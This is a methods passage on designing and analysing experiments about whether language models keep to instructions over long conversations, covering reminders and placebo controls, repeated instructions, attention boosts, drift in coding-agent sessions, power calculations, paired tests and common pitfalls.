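6. Hold the earlier replies fixed, or add an arm that regenerates the final reply from an unaltered history. Identical inputs can give different results even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits under that setting, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

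7. Decide in advance how large a difference between the neutral and plain arms would matter, and run enough trials to detect it. Report both parts of the loss in percentage points with their intervals. A statement that content explains 62% or 100% of an effect hides how small or uncertain that effect is.

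## Repeating the instruction during the conversation

Suppose the user in the Lisbon conversation repeats the three-sentence limit just before the earthquake question, and the assistant keeps to it. A natural conclusion is that the model had been losing track of the limit and the reminder brought it back. But the repetition changed at least four things at once:

- It reset the instruction distance to zero.
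- It put a second copy of the limit into the conversation.
- It interrupted a run of questions and answers with a short exchange of a different kind.
- It signalled that the limit matters to the user.

The signal also depends on timing. After a five-sentence reply, the repetition reads as a complaint. After a short reply, it reads as emphasis.

Few experiments separate these changes. Robinette and colleagues had the user state the constraint in every message, which both added copies and reduced the distance to zero. Mittal tested a reminder by adding a heading above the constraint that called it important and a reminder sentence after the task, so any gain could come from either.

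### Arms that separate the changes

In each arm below, 40 filler turns follow the opening turn. The assistant answers every inserted message with "Understood."

| Arm | Opening turn | Turn before the test request | Copies of the limit | Instruction distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | Limit | None | 1 | 40 turns |
| Placebo | Limit | "I arrive on Friday and leave on Tuesday." | 1 | 41 turns |
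| Pointer | Limit | "Remember the instruction I gave you at the start." | 1 | 41 turns |
| Moved | Travel dates | Limit | 1 | 0 turns |
| Copied | Limit | Limit | 2 | 0 turns |
| Early copies | Limit, stated twice | Travel dates | 2 | 41 turns |

The *placebo* is an unrelated message in the same format as the reminder. If compliance is higher with the placebo than with no reminder, some of a reminder's benefit comes from the interruption or from the one-word "Understood.", which is itself an example of a short reply. The pointer adds a signal that the instruction still matters but doesn't restate it. Comparing the copied and moved arms shows whether the old copy still helps once there is a new one. The copied and early-copies arms contain the limit the same number of times, so a difference between them comes mainly from how close the second copy is to the test request.

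The limit does not yet apply to the filler replies in the moved arm. *SEQUOR*'s replacement constraints resemble this arm, and the recovery after each replacement suggests that one fresh copy of the instruction can be enough.

### Copies and placement in a single prompt

*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested the number of copies of an instruction separately from their placement, though not in a conversation. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions and were told to write eight headed sections in a fixed order. This instruction could appear in the system message, before the question, after it, or in any combination of the three. A program checked all eight sections.

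| Placement of the instruction | Copies | Replies that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 1 | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% |
| System message and before | 2 | 91.5% |
| System message and after | 2 | 94.5% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% |
| All three places | 3 | 93.2% |

The instruction-following rate averaged 90.2% with one copy of the instruction and 93.2% with two, while a third copy added nothing. When the only copy was at the end, the rate was 89.3%, slightly below the average for single copies in the system message or before the question. Adding a copy at the end to one already in place raised the rate by 3.3 points. But when the instruction was already before the question, adding a copy to the system message lowered the rate by about a point.

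The gain may also matter less than it looks. In a blinded check of 30 pairs where the program scored the reply written with two copies of the instruction higher, a human reader saw no difference in 20 and preferred the two-copy reply in the other 10. The share of replies that committed to an answer too early, which the instruction prohibited, rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two.

In these prompts the instruction was never more than about one exam question away, so repeating it could hardly shorten that distance. The results can't explain why Robinette and colleagues found an advantage for stating the constraint in every message. An arm with the constraint only in the last message would show how much of that advantage came from the copies in earlier messages.

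### Drift in real coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment with reminders and placebos. They collected 57 working sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Each session contains between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and 48 of the 57 concern software engineering. To test a model partway through a session, they copied the session up to that point, added a question, scored the answer and discarded the copy, so that no test question could influence a later one.

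The questions ask about the model, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that simply names Python as the model's favourite scores 0. Nobody in the sessions had told the model to disclaim preferences, so the score measures how the model replies more than whether it obeys a constraint.

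As a control, each model also answers the question after meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and turn structure. Ding and colleagues define drift as the score after this text minus the score after the real session. In one session of 1,242 turns, drift was at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. Across all 57 sessions, it averaged 0.17 points in Claude Sonnet 5.

The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and became slightly smaller later in the sessions. In one session that was sampled more densely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 points after a single message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no drift after five messages and 0.68 points after 25. Compaction, in which the software replaces older messages with a summary, changed the drift by only −0.03 points on average across 169 cases.

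The lack of growth in the main runs is weaker evidence about length than it seems. Those runs gave the model a fixed-size window of each session, so a later checkpoint did not mean a longer prompt. A repeat with complete sessions also found no growth, but its interval for the change from start to end was −0.17 to 0.18 points, so it could have missed a change as large as the average drift.

The kind of text mattered more than the particular history. Scores after a shuffled session or one from an unrelated project were, on average, within 0.02 points of those after the original session. The amount of text may matter too. Scores after a real session were 0.68 points lower than with no earlier conversation, but only 0.20 points lower than after placeholder text. Subtracting one from the other, as with length-matched controls, would attribute about 0.48 points of the drop to adding text of any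 kind and 0.20 to the real content. Ding and colleagues nevertheless say that content-free text does not produce a comparable shift.

The absolute size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Five judges' average drift scores for the same model ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points, so the judges disagreed on the direction of the drift. But they agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

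In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested three newer models on ten sessions with the original judge. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any model in the corpus-wide tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 drifted by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Newer models are therefore not consistently more stable on this measure.

### A reminder against placebos

The reminder in these experiments is a four-message exchange of about 78 tokens. The user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the model acknowledges this. The user then asks for a command with no explanation, and the model gives only the command. The placebos also have four messages but concern numbered lists, unit conversions or headings for notes.

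The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions, with 300 answers per arm.

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) | Gain over no insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | – |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| Reminder | 2.91 | 1.37 |
| Reminder text twice, without the example command | 2.99 | 1.45 |

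The placebos raised the score by roughly 0.35 to 0.62 points, even though they contain nothing about preferences. Up to 45% of the reminder's gain could therefore come from any short, orderly exchange. Ding and colleagues report that the reminder beat the best placebo by 0.91 points, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.02, but this comparison excludes the numbered-list placebo, which they had designed earlier. The reminder beat that placebo by 0.75 points.

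The reminder's effect did not fade within the distances tested. Questions came from 0 to 100 or more messages after the insertion, and the reminder scored 0.83 points higher than the unit-conversion placebo immediately afterwards and 0.99 points higher at the far distance. Repeating the reminder every 30 messages made no clear difference, but a single insertion already scored 2.91 out of 3, which left almost no room for improvement. To find out how often a reminder is needed, an experimenter has to start with one whose effect fades.

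The arm that stated the text twice has the same ceiling problem. One copy came before the session and another just before the question, and the result was 0.08 points better than the four-message reminder. This doesn't show that the second copy helped, because in a separate test the sentence about being an AI assistant was enough by itself to reach the maximum score in three of four Claude models. The second copy was also always next to the question, so this arm provides no evidence about fading.

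I doubt that the reminder reversed the drift. Its gain of 1.37 points is about eight times the average drift in Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.1 had no measurable drift in the long session, yet the reminder raised its score from 0.93 to 2.77. A simpler explanation is that the reminder gave these models a new instruction that practically dictates the answer to a question about favourite languages.

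One arm did repeat the user's original goal from the session, word for word, and its scores faded towards those with no insertion. The questions asked about the model's preferences, to which the goal was largely irrelevant. The result would be worrying for reminders if the questions had tested whether the model still pursued the goal.

### The placebo in a test of compliance

Ding and colleagues also measured compliance directly in 20 sessions with high drift. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 for output in four exact formats, such as a small data table or ten words reversed and capitalised, and checked the replies with a program. The table shows the percentage of correct replies.

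| Inserted text | Just after insertion | About 100 messages later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Reminder | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 97.1 | 81.7 |

Compliance rose by 13 points with the role reminder and by 15 with the placebo. Averaged over both distances, the reminder's advantage over the placebo was 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 5.6. Without the placebo, the 13-point rise would have looked like an effect of reminding the model of its role.

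Most failures were correct answers wrapped in code block formatting. Both inserted exchanges end with a bare answer, a command in one and a number in the other. The model probably imitated these examples, which would explain why the effect had mostly disappeared 100 messages later.

None of the four formats was a standing constraint, because the test request itself stated the format. Still, the experiment shows why a reminder about the three-sentence limit needs a placebo with an equally short reply. A version in which the assistant acknowledges the reminder at length would also help, because a brief acknowledgement makes a length limit easier to follow but wouldn't do the same for a ban on a word.

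### Timing, content and intervals

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders and times to give them. Four models played a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The experiment had 1,200 conversations, each with 14 messages from either side. After every four messages, four model judges rated the student's symptoms on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

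Some reminders restated the full description of the student. Others were just two sentences telling the model to remember the description in its system prompt. The reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from the first rating. In a further arm, another model checked which symptoms had changed and wrote an instruction about them.

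| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Pointer | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Pointer | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full restatement | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full restatement | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggered reminders had no clear overall advantage over scheduled ones. They were also more frequent, with a median of four or five per conversation against three on the fixed schedule. Restating the description worked somewhat better than only pointing to it, which had about two-thirds of the effect. There was no placebo, so some of that effect may have come from the interruption. The tailored instruction's large lead is hard to interpret because its writer saw the questionnaire items used to score it.

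Triggered timing can also bias the analysis, because the conversations in which the model drifts most get the most reminders. A simple comparison could then make reminders look harmful. The same bias affects records of ordinary chats, where users tend to repeat an instruction because the model has just broken it. Assigning reminders at random avoids this bias.

In this experiment, each reminder disappeared after one reply. Each rating covered two of the student's replies, so the student had a reminder in view for at most one of them. When a reminder came between two ratings on the fixed schedule, scores fell by 0.6 points if it was a pointer and rose by 0.8 if it was a full restatement. Scores fell by about five points between ratings with no reminder between them, although this average includes the steep initial drop before any reminder.

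The reminders seem to have raised the next rating more than they slowed the decline. This affects how to read the percentages in the table, because the fixed schedule placed its last reminder just before the final rating. An additional arm with a denser schedule, which had reminders after every rating from the second to the sixth, supports this interpretation. At the sixth rating, which came just after a reminder only in the denser schedule, scores in that arm were 3.4 points higher with pointers and 4.6 points higher with restatements. At the seventh, which came just after a reminder in both schedules, the differences were only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

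If the user repeats the three-sentence limit every ten turns, the test request might come one turn or nine turns after the latest copy. Reminders every five turns would look better than reminders every ten partly because the latest one tends to be closer. To compare the two schedules fairly, the experimenter should test them at the same distance from the latest copy. Testing each schedule at several distances shows how quickly the effect fades. Earlier reminders should stay in the conversation, as they would in an ordinary chat, so that they can still affect the response.

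Reminding the model before every message avoids the cycle but can have side effects. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, number each reply and flag records it had already seen. When irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. An exact reminder of the current count before every message prevented all these errors and worked better than neutral text of the same length. A test of whether a single reminder would be enough was inconclusive.

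However, when the task's rules were repeated before every record, the model made a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 records in all eight runs. Such mistakes were rare without the repetition. A reminder of a count differs from a restated constraint because it supplies a fact that the model needs for its next reply. Even so, the result is a good reason to score the rest of the task as well as the repeated constraint.

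### Raising attention without adding text

A second copy of an instruction doubles its weight in the softmax formula. Adding $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the score of the original copy has the same effect:

$$\frac{e^{s^* + \ln 2}}{e^{s^* + \ln 2} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{2e^{s^*}}{2e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This attention boost adds no message, leaves the distance unchanged and gives the model no information about the user's priorities. Experimenters can therefore use it to test the effect of extra attention separately from everything else that a repetition changes. They need access to the model's internal computations, which rules out most commercial models.

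Like Li and colleagues in 2024, Xiang (2026) directly increased attention to the prompt in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. The boost grows with the logarithm of the text's length, to cancel the dilution of the prompt. For the main measurement, Xiang gave two copies of a model different prompts followed by the same text and measured how fast the difference between their internal states faded. If that difference shrinks in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, a larger $\alpha$ means faster fading.

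In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a very small model, the full boost lowered $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.25. As a placebo, Xiang also applied an equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt. That lowered $\alpha$ only to 0.53, so most of the improvement came from attention to the prompt itself. The full boost also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16%. At half strength, the boost lowered $\alpha$ to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6%.

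The compliance tests used an instruction to answer only in French. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote single texts of 2,048 tokens, the half-strength boost raised the share entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed in French throughout in 25 of 32 without a boost, 27 and 29 with two strengths of the growing boost, and 27 and 28 with constant boosts of the same average size. Xiang describes these differences as trends, and even the largest has a 95% interval from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 30.

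The boost can also make a model talk about its instruction instead of just following it. When Xiang forced Qwen2.5-1.5B to write texts of a fixed length, the share of texts that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69% with the boost. Much of this discussion was filler written after the story had ended, and later replies in the multi-turn test showed no such increase.

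A French-only rule is not ideal for testing attention over several turns, because each French reply is an example that encourages the model to keep using French. Xiang found that a text's language can persist in this way even as the prompt's direct influence fades. The experiment would be more informative if it used a constraint that didn't apply to the earlier replies, scripted those replies, and then gave the same test request with and without the attention boost. Adding an arm with a second written copy of the instruction would show whether repetition has any effect that extra attention does not.

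## Sample size, analysis and a complete worked design

An experiment with every control described so far would need thousands of conversations, most of them irrelevant to the claim being tested. The example below follows one constraint, "never use bullet points", from the research question to the conclusion. Its results are illustrative.

### The claim and the cells it needs

The experiment tests whether, in conversations of equal length, the model obeys the ban on lists less often when 8,000 tokens of conversation separate the ban from a request that invites a list than when the ban comes right before the request. "Do models forget the ban in long conversations?" would be too vague to test, because "long" could refer to length or distance and "forget" assumes a cause. The experimenter also decides in advance the smallest difference that would matter, here 10 percentage points.

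Five things could vary:

- The filler totals 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.
- All of the filler comes before the ban, or 8,000 tokens of it come after.
- The filler is on the same topic as the test request or on another one.
- The test request is easy or hard to answer without bullet points.
- The user states the ban once, never states it, or states it once and repeats it just before the request.

Crossing these factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 cells. Eight are redundant because there is no distance to vary if the user never states the ban, and another eight because repeating a ban that is already next to the request is pointless. Testing the claim requires only three of the remaining 32 cells.

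| Arm | Order of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Late | 8,000 tokens of filler, the ban, the test request |
| Early | The ban, 8,000 tokens of filler, the test request |
| Never stated | 8,000 tokens of filler, the user's travel dates, the test request |

All three arms use hard requests and filler on another topic. The result will not apply to easy requests, single-topic conversations or reminders, but the claim doesn't cover those.

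### The scripts, the requests and the scoring

The ban reads "In all your replies, never use bullet points, even inside a numbered list", and the scripted assistant answers "Understood." The filler consists of questions that normally take a sentence or two of prose to answer. These replies are weak examples of obeying the ban, since they would be unlikely to contain bullet points anyway. They may still make the model more inclined to write prose, and the never-stated arm measures that effect. The late and early arms contain the same text in a different order.

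A program can score the replies, but a careless rule may miscount bullet points. Gamage's program would have missed those written with the "•" symbol and counted a dividing line of spaced asterisks as a bullet point. The experimenter should search for every common bullet symbol and read a sample of replies from each arm.

The experiment has 300 items, each with its own filler and a test request such as "What should I pack for a week in Lisbon?" A pilot helps to choose requests that usually produce bullet points when there is no ban, but only sometimes produce them just after the ban. The experimenter should then discard the pilot replies, because a request that passed the pilot partly by luck will tend to do worse the next time. If the pilot replies served as the late arm, that drop would look like an effect of distance.

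Choosing items by how well models do on them in long conversations can hide an effect of length. *ComplexIF* kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint at the end of the full conversation in at least one of eight attempts. If length had made some tasks too hard for that model, this filter would have removed them. This may partly explain why *ComplexIF* found no effect of length.

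### How many conversations

Gamage's figures of 73% and 33% for Mistral Large 3 at turns 5 and 16 come from 22 and 10 successes in 30 trials. A 95% Wilson interval shows how precisely each count measures the underlying rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

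For 22 of 30, this gives $(0.797 \pm 0.171)/1.128$, or about 56% to 86%. For 10 of 30, it gives about 19% to 51%. Combining the two intervals gives an interval of roughly 15 to 59 points for the 40-point fall. Thirty trials per cell can therefore show that a fall this large is real, but they measure its size poorly.

They would usually miss a fall of 10 points. *Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of independent trials needed in each arm to tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ is

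$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% needs $7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01$, or about 290, trials per arm. With 30 trials per arm, the power would be about 15%. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% needs about 1,090 trials per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many trials as detecting a simple difference of the same size. To show that distance lowers compliance by 10 points more for hard requests than for easy ones, the experimenter has to subtract one difference from another. Random error then comes from four cells instead of two, so each cell needs about twice as many trials, or 580, for a total of about 2,320.

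### Why repeated runs of one script count for less

These numbers assume independent trials, but 290 runs of one script are not independent. They share the same filler and request, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In Gamage's arm without added tools, all the trials in a cell followed one script, with the model at temperature zero. The interval of 56% to 86% therefore describes further runs of that conversation, and compliance in other debugging sessions could be well outside it.

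Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With $n$ items and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{replies}}/K}{n}$$

Here $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance between items and $V_{\text{replies}}$ is the variance between replies to the same item. More replies per item reduce only the contribution from $V_{\text{replies}}$. In Miller's example, the items' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so $V_{\text{items}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{replies}}$ is 1/6. The table applies those values to three ways of collecting 300 replies.

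| Items | Replies per item | Standard error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 300 | 29 |

Treating all 300 replies as independent would give an error of 2.9 points or less in every row. The same problem occurs in real data. The standard error on a reading test tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, when Miller accounted for several questions sharing each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Its remedy is to resample whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. An experimenter whose items share filler scripts should likewise resample whole scripts.

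Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. It makes repeated runs more alike but can increase the differences between items, because a request the model would satisfy 60% of the time becomes one it nearly always satisfies. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between items triples. Miller recommends testing a model at the temperature of interest and averaging the scores of several replies if necessary.

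### Pairing the arms

Each of the 300 items appears in every arm, so the experimenter can compare each early conversation with its late twin. Items that succeed in both arms or fail in both carry no information about which arm does better. *McNemar's test* uses only the *discordant* items, which succeed in one arm and fail in the other. These are illustrative results:

| | Early arm complies | Early arm breaks the ban | Total |
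|---|---|---|---|
| Late arm complies | 195 | 45 | 240 |
| Late arm breaks the ban | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

Compliance is 80% in the late arm and 70% in the early arm. If distance made no difference, the 60 discordant items should split about evenly, but they split 45 to 15. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15} = 15$$

A value this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. The 95% interval for the difference is 5.1 to 14.9 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to 3.1–16.9 points.

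Pairing also reduces the number of conversations needed. If the two arms give different results on a fifth of the items, about 150 pairs would be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 70%, compared with 290 independent conversations per arm. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar reduction in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, where the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. The reduction disappears if success in one arm is unrelated to success in the other. The experimenter can't know in advance whether they will be related, which is a good reason to keep 300 items.

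Statistical power depends more on the number of discordant items, those with different outcomes in the two arms, than on the total. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example in which 35 of 200 items are discordant and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 8.3 points. By the same formula, if only 10 of the 200 items were discordant, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.4 points. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, calculates that a three-to-one split becomes detectable at about 30 discordant pairs. A 50-item experiment would reach that number only if 60% of its items were discordant.

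Kotawala also warns of a common mistake, which is to start from a formula that includes the random error of only one arm and then reduce the result to allow for pairing. This gives about half the correct sample size. As a check, a calculator for two independent arms should return about 290 per arm when comparing 80% with 70%. If it returns about 146, it has left out one arm's error.

### The verdict

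The experimenter should write down the decision rules before seeing any results. If the whole interval for late minus early is above zero, distance lowers compliance. If the whole interval is also above 10 points, the loss is large enough to matter. An interval entirely between −10 and 10 rules out a difference that matters in either direction. An interval that includes both zero and 10 is inconclusive.

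The illustrative interval of 5.1 to 14.9 points supports the claim that distance lowers compliance, but it doesn't establish whether the loss reaches 10 points. If 20% of replies in the never-stated arm contain no bullet points, then by the formula used earlier for VerIFY, the ban corrects 75% of otherwise failing replies in the late arm and about 63% in the early arm. The result doesn't show that attention is the cause, and the early ban may also do worse because it comes at the start of the conversation.

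Two further checks help to show that the procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model and tests conditions with a known effect. The experimenter could likewise run the late arm twice and expect no difference, then fill a small set of conversations with bulleted replies and expect a clear fall. With the late arm repeated, the experiment takes 1,200 replies, compared with 13,920 for running all 48 cells with 290 replies each.

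### A regression for the larger design

Suppose the experimenter later asks whether distance matters more for hard requests or after a change of topic. That requires the 16 cells in which the user states the ban once. A *logistic regression* can then estimate all the effects together by modelling the logarithm of the odds of compliance. If $p$ is the probability of compliance, the model is

$$\begin{aligned}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = {} & \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_D D + \beta_T T + \beta_H H \\ & + \beta_{LD} LD + \beta_{LT} LT + \beta_{LH} LH + \beta_{DT} DT + \beta_{DH} DH + \beta_{TH} TH\end{aligned}$$

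Each variable is 0 or 1. $L$ is 1 for 16,000 tokens of filler and 0 for 8,000. $D$ is 1 if 8,000 tokens separate the ban from the request and 0 if the ban comes right before it. $T$ is 1 for filler on another topic, and $H$ is 1 for a hard request. The values below are illustrative.

| Coefficient | Value | Odds multiplied by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | 3.0 | – | Compliance of 95% when all four variables are 0 |
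| $\beta_L$ | −0.1 | 0.90 | Effect of 8,000 more tokens before the ban, at the same distance |
| $\beta_D$ | −0.3 | 0.74 | Effect of moving the ban 8,000 tokens back, at the same length |
| $\beta_T$ | −0.1 | 0.90 | Effect of filler on another topic |
| $\beta_H$ | −1.5 | 0.22 | Effect of a hard request |
| $\beta_{LD}$ | −0.2 | 0.82 | Extra effect of distance in the longer conversation |
| $\beta_{LT}$ | 0 | 1.00 | Extra effect of length when the topic changes |
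| $\beta_{LH}$ | 0 | 1.00 | Extra effect of length when the request is hard |
| $\beta_{DT}$ | 0 | 1.00 | Extra effect of distance when the topic changes |
| $\beta_{DH}$ | −0.25 | 0.78 | Extra effect of distance when the request is hard |
| $\beta_{TH}$ | 0 | 1.00 | Extra effect of a topic change when the request is hard |

Because the model includes interactions, each of the coefficients $\beta_L$ to $\beta_H$ is the effect of its variable when the other three are 0, not its average effect over all the cells. For example, $\beta_D$ is the effect of distance for an easy request in a shorter conversation on one topic. Coding the variables as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 would make these coefficients average effects.

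For a hard request after filler on another topic, the log-odds are 3.0 − 0.1 − 1.5 = 1.4 with a fresh ban, which is 80% compliance. Distance subtracts 0.3 and 0.25, leaving 0.85, or 70%. For an easy request, the same distance lowers compliance only from 95% to 93%. Reporting these percentages along with the coefficients is better, since few readers can judge a change in log-odds.

The standard errors have to allow for items that appear in several cells. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this by giving each question, or cluster of questions, its own random effect, and the method can compare any number of models. Testing six interactions in each of five models makes 30 tests, and one or two should appear significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects exist. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing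 models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

In this design, length and distance are uncorrelated because each length occurs equally often with each distance. In natural conversations, they rise together. If their correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$. This factor is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95, so the standard errors more than triple. One sample might then give coefficients of −0.9 for length and +0.3 for distance, and another +0.2 and −0.8. The two effects add up to −0.6 in both samples, but we can't tell from either one how much is due to length. A symptom of this problem is that estimates change sign when a few conversations are left out.

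### How good designs still go wrong

**Floors and ceilings.** If nearly every reply complies or nearly every reply fails, the arms can't differ much. A small number of discordant items is the warning sign. In one analysis in *ComplexIF*, none of the 14 models solved 421 of the 1,168 tasks and every model solved 46, so two-fifths of the tasks couldn't reveal any difference between those models. For Qwen 3.5, Gamage could not reliably estimate how the gap between prohibitions and requirements changed with turns, because the added tools had pushed the model's compliance with the bullet-point rule close to zero from the first test turn.

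**Longer replies.** If a model is told not to use bullet points and each paragraph has a 2% chance of containing one, 82% of ten-paragraph replies comply and 67% of twenty-paragraph replies do. A model that writes more in long conversations would then show a 15-point fall in compliance without becoming more likely to use bullet points in a given paragraph. Experimenters can check for this by recording the length of every reply. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which studied the effect of users pressing for more, found a loss under pressure of 0.320 points on a four-point scale before adjusting for the length of the final proposal and 0.319 after, so longer proposals do not explain the loss. Experimenters should report both figures, because longer replies may be one of the ways distance reduces compliance, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Scoring only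 the first 150 words of each reply is another check.

**Scoring errors that vary between arms** can create a false difference in compliance. If true compliance is 80% in both arms, but the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good replies in one and 10% in the other, measured compliance will be 78% and 72%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges' accuracy generally declined with text length on three datasets, but not on others. The only way to tell whether a judge's errors differ between arms is to have people score a random sample from every arm without knowing which arm each reply came from. Judges can also be too lenient. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, people marked a constraint as unsatisfied in 61 of 486 cases, while the judge did so in 26. Switching judges between arms would add more error, since the choice of judge changed a model's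 score in *ComplexIF* by 5 to 9 points.

**The context may be cut off without warning.** If the oldest messages are dropped when a conversation no longer fits, as happened in *SEQUOR*, the ban disappears from the early arm but not from the late arm. This could look like an effect of distance, but the early arm would fall suddenly to the never-stated rate and the model would fail to recall the ban. Putting a code word in the first message and asking about it in a separate copy of the conversation tests for this directly. The input token count that many services report should also match the length of the script. *ComplexIF* measured its prompts for each family of open models and removed 26 tasks that would not fit.

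**Empty and truncated replies.** *ComplexIF* counts empty and truncated replies as failures. Of 17,430 replies in its main test of format constraints, 249 were empty, and 246 of those came from proprietary models. Some services return nothing when a filter blocks a prompt. In another run, Qwen3.5 9B used up its token budget on 907 of 1,245 tasks because reasoning at temperature zero made it loop. With the recommended sampling settings, this happened on only 2.1% of tasks. Counting such failures separately in each arm prevents an experimenter from mistaking technical faults for failures to follow instructions.

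### When failure ends the conversation

In some studies, the model's performance determines how long the conversation lasts. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, EvolIF. A simulated user switches between topics and adds, changes or removes constraints, and the conversation ends after three failed replies in a row. Across 150 conversations, the ten models' average conversation lengths ranged from 7.9 turns for Mistral-Large-3 to 19.3 for GPT-5.

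Length is an outcome here, and a useful one for anyone who wants to know how soon a user might give up. It cannot show that added turns cause failures. If a model fails each turn independently with a constant probability $q$, the average length until three failures in a row is

$$\frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}$$

A model that fails 40% of its turns would last 24 turns on average, one that fails 50% would last 14, and one that fails 60% would last 9. The number of surviving conversations would fall steadily in all three cases, even though none of the models gets worse over time.

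GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If those failures were independent, its conversations would have lasted about 68 turns on average, but they lasted only 19, so the failures came in clusters. Compliance decay could cause this, but so could a hard constraint that stays in force for several turns. For example, the ten models followed, on average, only 36% of instructions to use a keyword an exact number of times.

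The stopping rule also limits other scores, because each conversation has to end with three failures in a row. Jia and colleagues report that every model recovered after fewer than 30% of its failures, and they treat this as a general weakness. But GPT-5 averaged about five failures per conversation. In a conversation with five failures, the last has no following turn and at most two of the other four can be followed by a recovery, so the recovery rate can't exceed 50%. The stability score, the average share of fully successful turns, can't exceed 62.5% in an 8-turn conversation or 84% in a 19-turn one.

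Compliance at each turn would be misleading too, because only conversations in which the model has done well reach turn 20. Long conversations could appear to improve compliance. To study the effect of length, an experimenter should assign each conversation's length in advance and continue to that point however often the model fails.

### From scripts to real conversations

An experiment with scripted filler can show that distance from an instruction lowers compliance under stated conditions, but the size of the drop is less likely to carry over to ordinary use.

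Unlike scripted test requests, which make sense by themselves, real requests often depend on earlier messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that the user's final message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had written in the whole conversation. The figure is low mostly because final messages are short, but a model that reads "add the tram times and make it shorter" still has to look back for the task. Looking back might lead the model to apply an old constraint again, or to attend to everything except that constraint.

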